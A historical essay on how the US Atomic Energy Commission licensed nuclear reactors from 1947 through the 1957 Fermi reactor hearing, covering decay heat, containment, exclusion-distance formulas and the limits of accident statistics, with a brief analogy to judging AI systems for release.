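# How the United States licensed nuclear reactors before it could calculate their risk, and what that suggests for regulating AI

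## What could go wrong in a reactor, and why nobody could say how likely it was

From 1947 until the mid-1970s, the United States approved nuclear reactors without a usable estimate of how likely any of them was to have a severe accident. The approvals came from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that Congress created in 1946 to run the entire American nuclear program, including weapons. It began licensing privately owned power plants after 1954. Its reviewers assumed an accident about as bad as they thought plausible and asked designers to show that it would not harm the public. They also preferred sites far from cities and wanted several layers of protection around the fuel, so that one failure would not hurt anyone. The government did not publish its first full calculation of the odds, the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), until 1975, when dozens of plants were already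 running. That year the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's licensing work.

### Heat that outlasts the chain reaction

A reactor makes heat by fission. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, it releases energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Operators control the reaction with control rods, which absorb neutrons. In most American nuclear power plants, water carries heat away from the fuel in the core, and the heat makes steam that drives a turbine. The pieces of the split nuclei, called fission products, stay in the fuel. Most are radioactive, and because of them a reactor accident can threaten people many miles away.

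*The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a paper by McCullough, Mills and Teller for the 1955 Geneva conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, quantified the hazard. C. Rogers McCullough chaired the Safeguards Committee, a panel of outside experts that had reviewed reactor safety for the AEC since 1947, and the physicist Edward Teller had chaired it before him. The paper's example was a reactor producing 250 megawatts of heat, or about 60 megawatts of electricity, which is small by later standards. A day after shutdown, its fission products would still be as radioactive as about 300 tons of radium. A year of operation would leave roughly 100 kilograms of them, enough to contaminate a layer of air one kilometer deep and a thousand kilometers on each side to the limit of what radiation experts then considered tolerable.

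If too many neutrons go on to cause further fissions, a reactor can run away, its power rising a thousandfold in less than a second. But the fuel soon heats up, melts or moves apart, and that stops the reaction. McCullough and colleagues reckoned that even in the fastest reactors the result would be more like a car crash than a bomb, and they rejected as misleading the comparison with an atomic explosion that many people made in the 1950s. They worried instead that a runaway might break open the structure that held the fission products, or set off a chemical reaction between hot metal and water that released more energy than the runaway itself.

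The second route to disaster needs no runaway at all. Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but nothing can stop the fission products from decaying, and their decay gives off heat. McCullough and colleagues gave a formula for this decay heat in a reactor that has run for a long time:

P(t) = 0.07 × P₀ × t^(−0.2)

Here P₀ is the reactor's normal power and t is the time since shutdown in seconds, for any time longer than one second. The heat therefore starts at about 7% of full power and falls slowly. Each kind of fission product decays exponentially, but a core contains many kinds with very different lifetimes, so a tenfold increase in time cuts their combined heat by only a little over a third. In the 250-megawatt example, the core still gives off 11,000 kilowatts after ten seconds, 4,300 after 17 minutes and 1,700 after 28 hours. Larger reactors give off more, and in a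 large modern plant that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, even 1% of full power is 30 megawatts (Touran, 2011).

Suppose a pump breaks down, its power supply fails, or a coolant pipe breaks. A broken coolant pipe causes a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), which later became the central case in reactor licensing. The control rods go in and the chain reaction stops, but the decay heat builds up in the fuel and whatever touches it. The remaining water boils away, and the fuel heats up until it melts. McCullough and colleagues used the example of the Materials Testing Reactor, an AEC research machine in Idaho. Its fuel elements would melt from their own heat if someone lifted them out of the reactor into the open air, though they probably would not melt under water.

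So a reactor that has shut down still needs cooling, for days or longer. The 1955 paper suggested several ways to cool it when the main system fails: a reserve supply that flows by gravity or natural convection, standing pipe connections that an emergency crew could hook up to much as firefighters do, or a second set of pumps with its own piping and power source. Such ideas led to the emergency core cooling system (ECCS), the pumps, tanks and pipes that put water back on the core.

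### The barriers between fuel and public

Three barriers keep the fission products from escaping. The first is the cladding, a thin metal tube that seals in the fuel. The second is the reactor vessel, a heavy steel container that surrounds the core and, with its attached piping, holds the cooling water. The third is the containment, a strong and nearly airtight building around the whole system. McCullough and colleagues expected such a building to hold the fission products while they lost some of their radioactivity, after which operators could filter what remained and release it through a high stack.

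If the containment stays intact, a core can melt, and financially ruin its owner, without harming anyone outside. But decay heat can threaten all three barriers if it is not removed. It destroys the cladding first. Molten fuel can then damage the vessel, while steam and chemical reactions raise the pressure in the containment building. Until the mid-1960s the AEC and its advisers relied on the containment to hold, whatever had happened inside.

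If it did not hold, McCullough and colleagues warned, the authorities might have to evacuate a large city or give up a major watershed, even with good luck and no deaths. The site itself would very probably be off limits for years. The AEC's safety reviewers had a fair grasp of how bad an accident could be, though they are easy to caricature as complacent.

### One agency to promote and to regulate

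Civilian power was an afterthought in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act gave the government a monopoly over fissionable material and the plants that made or used it, and put five civilians in charge as the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose main business was weapons. *Controlling the Atom*, Mazuzan and Walker's history of early regulation, relates that the AEC had no central regulatory office in those years because it owned every reactor, and safety was a matter between the agency and its own contractors. The outside check came from the Safeguards Committee, which Teller recalled his impatient friends calling the Committee for Reactor Prevention.

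The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear energy to private companies. Congress passed it less because the country was short of electricity than because it feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first and wanted to show that the technology had uses besides bombs. The AEC now had three jobs: to continue making weapons, to "encourage widespread participation in the development and utilization of atomic energy", and to protect the public from the new industry's hazards.

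Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency, had considered giving development and regulation to separate bodies. They decided against it because there were too few trained people to staff two agencies, and because separate agencies might have worked against each other in such a new field. Mazuzan and Walker write that the conflict of interest seemed a minor drawback by comparison.

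The AEC's job of promoting nuclear power fairly soon came into conflict with its job of regulating safety. Early in 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby told his colleagues he feared that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation", and his view was common at the AEC. The Joint Committee also pushed for faster development, and in 1956 two of its members introduced a bill to make the AEC build six pilot power plants itself, which failed narrowly. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that the agency's tasks proved incompatible, and that the priority it gave to weapons and promotion gradually damaged its credibility on safety. The promoters did have their own reason to want safe plants, since everyone involved understood that one bad accident could finish the industry or set it back many years. But that reason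 was weaker for dangers that would probably not appear for decades.

The legal test left these officials a great deal of discretion. Under the 1954 Act, a licensed plant had to provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. Before allowing construction, the AEC asked for "reasonable assurance" that a company could build and run the plant at the proposed site "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". Nobody attached a number to any of these phrases. When McCullough explained to the Joint Committee in 1956 how reviewers decided that a hazard was low enough, he called it "a matter of competent judgment". The vagueness was useful because companies were proposing very different kinds of reactors, as the AEC wanted, and a detailed rule written for one design would have fitted the next badly. Reviewers could also apply the test without knowing any probabilities. But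 an outsider who suspected a wrong decision had no definite standard to judge it by.

### Two ways to judge a plant

Engineers can assess a plant's safety in two ways. In a deterministic analysis, they assume that a particular accident happens, such as the sudden break of a large coolant pipe, and calculate under pessimistic assumptions whether the plant's defenses could handle it. They do not consider how often such pipes break. In a probabilistic analysis, they list the ways an accident could happen and estimate how often each would occur and how much harm it would do. The modern form is called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

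The first method suited what people knew in the 1950s. They could calculate a core's decay heat at any moment after shutdown and estimate the cooling it needed. But the method covers only the accidents that somebody thought to assume, and reviewers include an accident because they find it plausible, which is already a rough judgment about probability. It also can't show whether a plant that passes will have a disaster once in a thousand years or once in a million.

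Some reviewers wanted probabilities very early. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how, in 1950, the Safeguards Committee grew alarmed that the AEC's plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, might suffer a more violent runaway than anyone had imagined. Its members noted that other technologies had probabilistic estimates of risk. Proof that the chance of disaster was only one in a million would have reassured them. General Electric, which ran Hanford for the AEC, tried to calculate probabilities but failed because it lacked operating experience and computing power.

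There was little experience with reactors anywhere. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) reports that the country had no viable civilian power project when Congress passed the 1954 Act. Outside the weapons and naval programs, it had a handful of experimental reactors, one of which had first produced a small amount of electricity in December 1951. By 1962 the AEC counted six power reactors of any size in operation. McCullough and colleagues noted in 1955 that there had been essentially no reactor accidents with serious consequences, so the statistics insurers normally rely on did not exist, and deciding what risk was acceptable would take judgment.

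A record without severe accidents is evidence of safety, but a short calculation shows how little it proves. Let r be the true rate of severe accidents per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). If accidents are independent and occur at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in N reactor-years is e^(−rN). That chance is 5% when r = ln(20)/N, or about 3/N, and smaller when r is higher. So N reactor-years without a severe accident rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/N.

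Even if each of the six power reactors of 1962 had already run for five years, 30 reactor-years without a severe accident would have ruled out only rates above one per ten reactor-years. A thousand reactor-years without one would still be consistent with a rate of three in a thousand, at which a fleet of a hundred plants would have a severe accident every three or four years. To support the one-in-a-million figure that the Safeguards Committee had wished for, if that means one chance in a million per reactor per year, the country would have needed three million reactor-years without an accident. A hundred plants would take 30,000 years to accumulate that many.

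The sum also overstates the evidence because it treats all reactors as identical. They differed in fuel, coolant and size, so years of safe operation at a small experimental reactor were weak evidence that a large commercial one of another type would be safe.

When there are too few accidents to count, analysts can estimate their likelihood from smaller failures that happen more often. For example, using invented figures, if a large pipe breaks once in a thousand reactor-years and the emergency pumps fail once in every thousand times they are needed, the two together should occur about once in a million reactor-years. Ordinary testing and record-keeping can provide each of the smaller figures. The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, and the total is right only if the analysts have thought of every important path to an accident. WASH-1400 eventually used this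 method, but in the 1950s nobody had the failure records for reactor pumps, valves and relays, or a systematic way of tracing how their failures combined.

Other industries had learned from their accidents, but Teller argued that reactor accidents could be too destructive for that. A mistake in the design of a car might kill up to ten people and one in an airplane 150, but a reactor that released its radioactive material in the wrong place could endanger a whole city. The trials, he wrote, "had to be on paper". The first engineer on the Safeguards Committee doubted that this was possible. He told Teller that safeguards should be based on experience rather than theory, and that reactors were too new for anyone to establish any. He resigned after one meeting, citing other duties.

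People deciding whether an AI system is fit for release now face much the same difficulty. They have no settled measure of its alignment, meaning whether it pursues what its developers intend. If it passes N tests without misbehavior, they get only the same 3/N upper bound on the rate of misbehavior, and only for situations like the ones tested. The reactor reviewers had to decide anyway, and the results of their decisions are on record.

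## 1947 to 1954: The worst accident on paper, and distance as protection

The Safeguards Committee started work in June 1947, with Edward Teller as chair and almost no accidents to learn from. Formally, it only advised the AEC's general manager on reactors that the government owned, and according to Mazuzan and Walker, the commissioners kept for themselves the decision of how to balance safety against the rest of the program. The committee held only twenty full meetings in its first six years, but it had great influence. ORNL, the AEC's laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, wrote in the foreword to one of its safety reports that the AEC required the committee's approval before anyone ran a new reactor or modified an existing one.

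### Imagining the worst accident

Teller called the committee's method a "simple procedure". A reactor's designers had to imagine the worst accident it could have and include equipment to prevent it. The committee then reviewed the plan and tried to think of something worse. If it found a plausible accident more serious than any the designers had discussed, it treated the analysis as inadequate. Teller thought that in most cases the exercise made everyone reasonably cautious, and the committee could tell the AEC that the reactor would be safe enough.

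By 1951 the AEC required this exercise in writing, as a hazard summary report. The designers had to describe the reactor and its site, list every feature they knew to be potentially dangerous, and supply the experiments, calculations and assumptions behind their assessment of each. They also had to estimate how much radioactive material would escape if something failed, and what damage it would do. For the site, they reported on drainage, earthquakes, weather, population distribution, and any vital industry or defense installation within range. The AEC staff read the report first. If there were no new issues, the committee could decide without a formal meeting. For new types of reactor or serious problems, the committee called in the staff and the contractor to answer questions.

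The "plausible mishap" soon got a more formal name, the maximum credible accident. According to NRC's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, an article by the agency's historian, designers had to show that the reactor could either prevent this accident or limit its effects. No design would pass a test that assumed every barrier in the plant failed at once, so the reviewers left out accidents they thought too far-fetched to be credible.

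Besides the danger to a city, Teller had a second reason for keeping the trials on paper. In 1953 he warned that one serious accident could be a "psychological disaster" that would hold back peaceful uses of the atom. Jack Devanney, a combative advocate of nuclear power who quotes the warning in his newsletter, thinks Teller's premise was false. He argues that the body repairs radiation damage when the dose arrives slowly, so a large release would do far less harm than burning fossil fuels does. Because his argument is about small doses received over a long time, it has less force against the committee's early rules, which dealt with people close to a wrecked reactor who might receive hundreds of roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) within hours.

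### A hazard report for the Materials Testing Reactor

The Materials Testing Reactor, the research reactor whose fuel would have melted in open air, is an example of how the procedure worked. The committee first considered it in February 1948, when the AEC was thinking of building it at Argonne National Laboratory's DuPage site, near Chicago, and running it at 30,000 kilowatts of heat. The members objected that its fuel might melt after shutdown and release as much as 9 million curies of gaseous fission products. (A curie is roughly the radioactivity of one gram of radium, so this was equivalent to about nine tons of radium.) They thought the most likely cause was a loss of cooling water, and that accidents or sabotage could cut off all three of the reactor's independent water supplies. They decided that the reactor would be unsafe at DuPage. Two of the project's scientists prepared a reply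 for a meeting that September, but the committee had already made up its mind and did not act on it. Later in 1948 the AEC decided to open a testing station in a remote area, and it chose a site near Arco, Idaho, for the reactor.

After construction began there in May 1950, the project's steering committee wrote its *Supplementary Report to Reactor Safeguard Committee* from an outline the Safeguards Committee had issued the year before. The report began with the loss of water. Researchers at Argonne had put a dummy fuel assembly in a column of water and heated it with a strong electric current. For 20 minutes, boiling carried heat away without damage to the assembly, at about thirty times the rate at which the real fuel would give off heat one minute after shutdown. So the fuel would not melt as long as water covered it. To keep a broken pipe outside the reactor from draining the tank, the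 designers looped the outlet pipes above the top of the core and added lines to break any siphon.

The designers then looked for the worst runaway. They knew how fast the control rods could be pulled out, and calculated that the control system could easily keep up. They also calculated that the safety rods could handle an instant increase of 1% in reactivity, a measure of how far a chain reaction is from holding steady. For larger jumps, they relied on effects that weaken the reaction as the reactor heats up. The chain reaction needs the water in this reactor to slow the neutrons down, so pushing water out of the core weakens it. A 6.6% fall in the water's density would cancel a 2% jump in reactivity. The aluminum fuel plates expand as they heat, and by their melting point this would have the same effect as a 5% fall in density if they heated evenly, which they would not. The designers expected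 the warming and boiling of the water to make up the difference.

The designers believed that in the worst theoretical accident, about a fifth of the fuel plates would melt, and the melting would stop the reaction. Up to 2 million curies of radioactive gas would enter the cooling water. They doubted that even 500,000 curies would escape the water system, but noted that nobody had attempted an accurate estimate. They also considered sabotage and air raids, and said the building would be a nearly ideal target for low-level bombing.

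The steering committee concluded that the reactor posed an "extremely minute probability" of danger to the people around it, and that a meltdown from loss of water was "extremely unlikely". It gave no figure for either, but its estimate of the worst accident depended on the second judgment. The estimated release of 2 million curies was less than a quarter of what the Safeguards Committee had feared in 1948, because the designers no longer included a meltdown of the whole core among the accidents they had to assume. They may well have been right, since they had improved the piping and run the experiments. But the committee could check their calculations of heat and density much more easily than their opinion that the water would stay in the tank.

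### A formula for distance

Idaho also gave the reactor miles of nearly empty land. Most early government reactors had no containment building, and distance was the main thing that would protect the public if the fuel melted. By 1948 the Safeguards Committee had a rule of thumb for how much of it a reactor needed:

R = 0.01 × √P

Here P is the reactor's thermal power in kilowatts and R is the radius in miles of an exclusion area, the land around the reactor that its operator had to control. The committee assumed the worst accident it could imagine in a reactor without containment, in which half of the fission products escaped and drifted away in a cloud. It allowed for the weather and the time people would need to get away. It set the radius so that a person at the edge would receive 300 roentgens over the whole body, enough to cause severe radiation sickness and kill some of those exposed.

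Mazuzan and Walker give the rule without its derivation, but a simple argument leads to the same form. The amount of radioactive material that escapes is proportional to the reactor's power. As the cloud drifts, it spreads both sideways and upward. If its width and its height each grow in proportion to the distance traveled, its concentration falls with the square of the distance. The dose D in roentgens is then:

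D = c × P / R²

where c is a constant that depends on the share released, the weather and how long people stay in the cloud. Setting D to 300 and solving for R gives R = √(cP/300), and the committee's factor of 0.01 corresponds to c = 0.03. Under these assumptions, someone at twice the exclusion distance would receive a quarter of the dose, or 75 roentgens.

The area inside the circle is πR², so it grows in direct proportion to power. Applied to reactors of different sizes, the rule gives:

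| Reactor | Thermal power | Exclusion radius | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reactor | 10 megawatts | 1 mile | 3 square miles |
| Materials Testing Reactor | 30 megawatts | 1.7 miles | 9 square miles |
| Power plant of about 60 megawatts electric | 250 megawatts | 5 miles | 79 square miles |
| Power plant of 1,000 megawatts electric | about 3,000 megawatts | 17 miles | about 940 square miles |

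A mile or two of empty land cost little at a government site in the desert, but a large commercial plant would have needed an area almost as big as Rhode Island. Each megawatt required the same amount of land, so a company could not save land by building one big plant instead of several small ones. Utilities also wanted to build close to their customers to save on transmission lines, and McCullough and colleagues conceded in 1955 that this often made a remote site unsatisfactory.

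The committee drew a second zone, the hazard area, around the exclusion area. People could live there, but the committee wanted no large or industrially important population center in it. It gave no formula for the outer edge, because the distance depended on the type of reactor and the local winds, terrain, water and earthquake risk, and could differ in each direction. It called this zone a "region of real but considerably smaller hazard", which it considered tolerable for any individual resident because of the distance and because a well designed and carefully run reactor was unlikely to have a major accident.

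The rule therefore still depended on probability. The committee assumed the accident would happen when it considered the area inside the boundary, but it accepted that an accident could harm people outside and relied on such accidents being rare. It had no estimate of how rare they were.

In the fall of 1950 the AEC set up another panel, the Industrial Committee on Reactor Location Problems, to weigh technical hazards against matters such as surrounding population density and property values. The two committees' work increasingly overlapped, and in July 1953 the AEC merged them into the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS). By 1955 its members included a Weather Bureau scientist, an insurance man and several people from chemical companies.

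### One in a million at Hanford

The government had put its plutonium reactors at Hanford largely because the site was isolated. But the distance needed to protect people depends on how severe an accident could be, and in 1950 the Safeguards Committee was alarmed by the possibility of a violent runaway worse than the one it had previously imagined. The AEC could move people farther away, change the reactors, or find evidence that the accident would almost never happen.

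The committee's wish for proof of a one-in-a-million chance belonged to the last of these. General Electric could not supply the probability, but Wellock writes that the company was confident it had not underestimated the harm an accident would do. Engineers could estimate the harm from the reactor's power, the share of its contents that might escape, and the weather, using either a measurement or a deliberately pessimistic assumption for each. They could not estimate the probability this way without records of how often equipment and operators failed.

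The committee did not make its figure a condition of operating, and Hanford's reactors went on producing plutonium.

### Fuel as the last step in North Carolina

North Carolina State College wanted to build a small research reactor on its busy campus in Raleigh, where it could have neither Hanford's isolation nor a one-mile exclusion area. It would be the first civilian reactor in the world. The AEC was keen to see it built, but had never approved a reactor outside its own program and had to invent a procedure.

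The Safeguards Committee asked the college for a hazard summary report covering a runaway reaction, a large release caused by fire, sabotage or an earthquake, and possible leaks and accidental exposures during everyday use. The college proposed a water boiler, a type of reactor in which the uranium fuel is dissolved in water. When the solution heats up, it expands and the chain reaction weakens, so a surge in power tends to stop itself. People at the time considered such a reactor "student-proof". The college added interlocks, which block unsafe operations, and very dense concrete shielding that would also discourage saboteurs.

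McCullough and colleagues preferred this kind of built-in stability to a reactor that depended on its control system, which a "mere gremlin" could upset. But they also wrote that a great enough fool could defeat any system.

The college could not commit money to such a long project without early approval, but it did not yet have a complete design for the committee to approve. According to the NRC account, the AEC dealt with this in two steps. Before construction began, the college had to settle the most important safety questions about the design. The AEC then promised by contract to supply the enriched uranium, but delivered none until the college had resolved every remaining question and the reactor had passed a final inspection. The chain reaction started in September 1953. The AEC later licensed commercial plants in a similar way, with one permit to build and another to operate.

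Holding back the fuel was a strong check. A reactor that has never run contains no fission products, so the building was no danger to anyone until the uranium arrived, and the college could not get fuel elsewhere because the government had a monopoly on fissionable material. But by the second step the college had already spent its money, so any serious flaw found then would have been expensive to fix. That mattered less with a small reactor of a type that tolerated mistakes than it would with a large power plant.

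### A steel building at West Milton

General Electric also needed a site for a submarine reactor it was developing for the AEC. It chose West Milton, New York, 25 to 30 miles from Schenectady, Troy and Albany. In the early 1950s its designers decided to enclose the whole reactor in a large steel containment building. Mazuzan and Walker call this a major precedent. Soon afterward Argonne housed a research reactor near Chicago in a gas-tight concrete building.

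The exclusion formula helps explain how a containment building can replace miles of land. The radius varies with the square root of the amount of material that escapes, so a building that cuts the release by a factor of 100 shrinks the radius by a factor of 10. For a plant of 3,000 thermal megawatts, the radius would be 1.7 miles instead of 17. To reduce it to one mile, the building would have to limit the release to about a sixth of 1% of the fission products, compared with the 50% the committee had assumed.

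The Materials Testing Reactor's building had been a modest step in this direction. It had automatic shutters, double doors for the staff and no windows, and its designers accepted that some gas would seep into the desert. A building near a city had to keep the gas in, and McCullough and colleagues noted that for some reactors it would need to be a gas-tight pressure vessel.

This made the maximum credible accident much more important. Under the distance rule, reviewers needed to know roughly how much radioactive material a reactor held, and it made little difference how the material got out. Distance would also protect people after an accident that nobody had foreseen, because it did not depend on a structure holding. The designers of a containment building had to decide how much pressure, heat and flying debris it would face, and they based those figures on the accident they had imagined.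 If they had missed a worse one, the building might fail with far more people living nearby than the old rule would have allowed.

The new approach spread quickly all the same. Westinghouse designed the power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, also in a fairly populous area, with a containment building. Every American power reactor designed after that had one, apart from some gas-cooled reactors and a few experimental ones at remote sites. The AEC never worked out how many miles of distance a containment building could replace. Its reviewers judged each site individually, and the agency had no formal rule on where to put reactors until 1962.

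## 1954 to 1961: Permits to build before the safety questions were answered

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 set up a two-step procedure for private reactors, much like the one the AEC had improvised for the college in Raleigh. A company first applied for a construction permit. When it had finished the plant, it applied for an operating license, which it needed before it could load fuel. At each step the AEC's staff studied the company's safety analysis, the Safeguards Committee did its own review, and the commissioners decided.

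The AEC could let a company start building a reactor before the design was finished. Under its regulation 50.35, a company could leave out technical information it did not yet have, as long as it listed what was missing and when it would supply it. The commissioners could then grant a provisional permit even if their "reasonable assurance" of safety covered only "a facility of the general type proposed". They had to be satisfied about the final design before the plant started up. Walker and Wellock write that AEC officials knew it was debatable to let companies build before every safety question was resolved, but saw no alternative if the country was to have nuclear power soon.

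### Why there was no reactor code

By the 1950s anyone building a steam boiler could follow a published code for its materials, construction and safety valves. American engineers had taken about a century to produce such a code. Boilers were killing steamboat passengers in the 1810s, and Congress passed its first law on the subject in 1838. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its boiler code in 1915, ten years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The engineers who wrote it could learn from thousands of explosions, and the technology was fairly settled.

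The staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) lacked firm answers on how radiation alters the materials in a reactor, how long steel lasts there under stress, and how water reacts with uranium or aluminum. The agency also wanted utilities to try different types of reactor to find out which worked best. In January 1955 it offered to do research for utilities that would pay for their own nuclear plants, and to waive its charges for lending them fuel for seven years. The AEC therefore judged each application separately.

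### A fast reactor near Detroit

The case that tested this approach began in January 1956, when the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a plant named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The 900-acre site was at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor would produce 100 megawatts of electricity, and its design was far more advanced than those of the two private plants the AEC had already approved.

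Those two were water-cooled reactors, in which water slows the neutrons to about a mile per second before they cause further fissions. The Fermi reactor was a fast breeder, with nothing to slow the neutrons, which would split uranium atoms at thousands of miles per second. Spare neutrons would turn the uranium-238 in a blanket around the core into plutonium, so the reactor would make about 1.2 times as much fuel as it used. Liquid sodium would carry away the heat. Sodium does this very well without high pressure, but it can burn or explode if it touches air or water.

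The change also removed a safeguard, because there was no water whose boiling would weaken the chain reaction, as in the Materials Testing Reactor. The designers of a fast reactor had to show that some other effect would do the same job. What they needed was a negative temperature coefficient. If α is this coefficient, a temperature rise of ΔT changes the reactivity by:

Δρ = α × ΔT

When α is negative, heat slows the chain reaction, so the core tends to stabilize itself, as the college's water boiler did. When α is positive, heat speeds up the chain reaction, which makes more heat, and above a certain reactivity the power rises too fast for any operator to control.

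The AEC's only experience of this kind came from Experimental Breeder Reactor-I (EBR-I), the small reactor in Idaho that had generated electricity in 1951. Experiments had shown that it had a positive coefficient under some conditions. To investigate, researchers ran it with greatly reduced coolant flow on November 29, 1955, knowing that the fuel might melt. The operator misunderstood an order and began to shut the reactor down with the slow, motor-driven control rods. The chief scientist hit the fast shutdown control, but part of the core had already melted. The incident took about two seconds. Analysts later attributed it to the fuel rods, which had bowed as they heated and so increased the reactivity.

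The Fermi plant could not rely on distance to protect the public. For a reactor producing 300 megawatts of heat, the committee's 1948 formula would have required an exclusion area 5.5 miles in radius, or about 94 square miles, and the site covered only 1.4 square miles. The plant relied instead on a steel containment building, which according to the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961) could hold an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT. No expert who testified in the case thought a larger explosion at all likely.

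But in March 1956 one of the company's own physicists, Wayne Jens, had described a worse possibility to the Safeguards Committee's fast-reactor specialists. He calculated that if the sodium boiled out and the surrounding blanket squeezed the core together, the accident would release as much energy as five tons of TNT. The two figures are not directly comparable, because much of that energy would heat the fuel instead of pushing on the walls. Jens had not yet calculated the energy of two other accidents on his list, and everyone at the meeting agreed that it was too early for firm conclusions.

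### What the committee could not assure

The full Safeguards Committee considered the application on June 3, 1956, and McCullough sent its advice to the AEC's general manager three days later. The members had seen no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach, but they didn't have enough information to assure anyone that it could run there "without public hazard".

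The committee wanted a clear demonstration that the Fermi design could not have a positive coefficient as large as EBR-I's, and evidence that pieces of a melting core could not fall together, restart the chain reaction and break open the containment. Above all, it wanted operating experience from a larger reactor of this kind. The AEC was planning one in Idaho, EBR-II, but did not expect to run it until 1959, and the company hoped to start the Fermi plant in 1959 or 1960. Even if the AEC sped up its research, the committee found it "impossible to say" whether enough data would arrive in time.

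Harvey Brooks, the Harvard professor who led the committee's fast-reactor group, explained to the AEC's staff that this was a compromise. The members differed over how likely the research was to provide the assurance they wanted. Brooks put his own confidence at about 95% and said that some colleagues' was as low as 50%. These percentages were the closest the dispute came to a probability, but they described confidence in a research program, not how often the reactor would have an accident.

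Brooks was one of the optimists, but he thought the lack of a prototype was a serious argument against the license. New technologies always brought surprises, he wrote, many of them in matters of "apparently trivial detail". A prototype might reveal problems that people had not thought of and so could not settle by experiment. He conceded that the same objection probably applied to every industrial reactor project. Some of his colleagues wanted a prototype at a remote site even if the experiments went well.

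He did not say whether the AEC should grant the permit. He thought that the committee's duty was to be as conservative as possible about the hazard, and that the commissioners had to decide what probability of an accident to accept for a program of national importance.

### The permit

The AEC's staff was more hopeful. On July 11 the company amended its application and promised to carry out many of the tests the committee had asked for. The staff agreed that nobody could yet give the assurance the committee wanted, but expected the answers to come in time. It doubted that any research would completely rule out a meltdown, but concluded that the containment would hold the maximum credible accident. Harold Price, who headed the licensing staff, told the commissioners that everyone agreed on what the known safety problems were but differed in their "degree of optimism or pessimism" about solving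 them.

In early August the commissioners voted three to one for the permit. Harold Vance, a former car-company executive, admitted that they would not ordinarily allow construction until they were satisfied that a plant met reasonable safety requirements. He said that waiting for that assurance "might delay a very important program", and he thought the chances of solving the problems were very good. He asked for the word "conditional" in the permit to make clear that the company could not run the reactor until the AEC was satisfied. Thomas Murray voted no after McCullough told him that the committee's view had not changed.

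McCullough later told his committee that the AEC had not really gone against its advice, because it had tied the permit to the research program. He called the result "temporarily a happy solution".

The AEC had made the decision look worse than it was. On June 28, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he had been invited to the groundbreaking on August 8 and planned to go, although the permit was still under review. The next day, Murray read the Safeguards Committee's conclusions to the same subcommittee to support a request for research money. Senator Clinton Anderson, the New Mexico Democrat who chaired the Joint Committee, demanded the full letter. The AEC sent it only on condition that he keep it confidential, and he returned it. The agency also refused to give a copy to the governor of Michigan, though Price had already given one to the company.

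Price wanted privacy because he feared that a single report would mislead anyone who had not followed the back-and-forth among staff, committee and applicant over each design. But the people near Lagoona Beach could not follow those discussions, which were private.

### Anderson's reforms and the insurance bill

Anderson accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings and had the Joint Committee's staff study the AEC's licensing methods. The staff considered moving the regulators into a separate agency but again advised against it because there were too few qualified people. Anderson adopted the staff's more modest proposals, which were to make the Safeguards Committee a permanent body established by law, make its reports on license applications public, and require the AEC to hold a public hearing on every reactor application.

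The AEC opposed all of this. Anderson overcame its resistance by putting his reforms into a bill that the agency and the industry badly wanted.

Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, far more than they offered any other industry, but the companies building reactors thought a severe accident could cost much more. The head of Consolidated Edison, which was building the Indian Point plant near New York City, said the company would not load fuel until somebody solved the insurance problem. General Electric threatened to stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois.

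Anderson and Representative Melvin Price of Illinois therefore proposed that the government provide another $500 million of coverage for each accident. The AEC at first objected to any fixed limit because it had no reliable way to estimate the damage. Anderson chose the figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a "blank check". WASH-740, a worst-case study that the AEC published in 1957, estimated that property damage could reach $7 billion. Under the bill, Congress could authorize more money after an accident, and owners had to pay into the scheme as the AEC licensed their plants.

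Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, including Anderson's reforms, in August 1957. The AEC accepted the reforms because it did not want to endanger the insurance. Walker and Wellock regard the act as partly a safety measure, because it guaranteed money for victims, but say its main purpose was to get companies to build reactors.

The reforms made it much harder for the AEC to overrule its experts quietly, but they did not change the test for a permit or give the committee a veto. The commissioners could still publicly approve another plant on the same kind of evidence they had for the Fermi reactor.

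### The unions' challenge

On August 31, 1956, three labor unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. Their motives were mixed. Mazuzan and Walker note that it was an election year and that the labor movement wanted the government, not private utilities, to lead the development of nuclear power. But the unions supported nuclear power, and Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers said they would wish the company well if the facts showed that the reactor was safe. The governor's advisers had meanwhile concluded that the permit's conditions adequately protected the public.

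The hearing ran from January to August 1957 and was the first public examination of a reactor's safety. Hans Bethe, the physicist advising the company, argued that engineers could test the finished reactor safely by varying its power slightly at a low level and measuring the response. He said that if the reactor was going to be unstable at 300 megawatts of heat, tests at 50 to 100 would give warning. Manson Benedict, a chemical engineer on the Safeguards Committee, agreed that such tests could show the safe limits, but he wanted to find the cause of EBR-I's instability and prove the method on a fast reactor before anyone tried it near Detroit. All the committee members questioned by the unions' lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, stood by their letter of June 1956, though they also said that research had advanced.

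During the hearing, the AEC signed a contract to give the company up to $4.45 million in research and other help. Reuther and Sigal told the Joint Committee that the agency had prejudged the case. The committee refused to authorize the money for the contract but provided $1.5 million for fast-reactor research in general.

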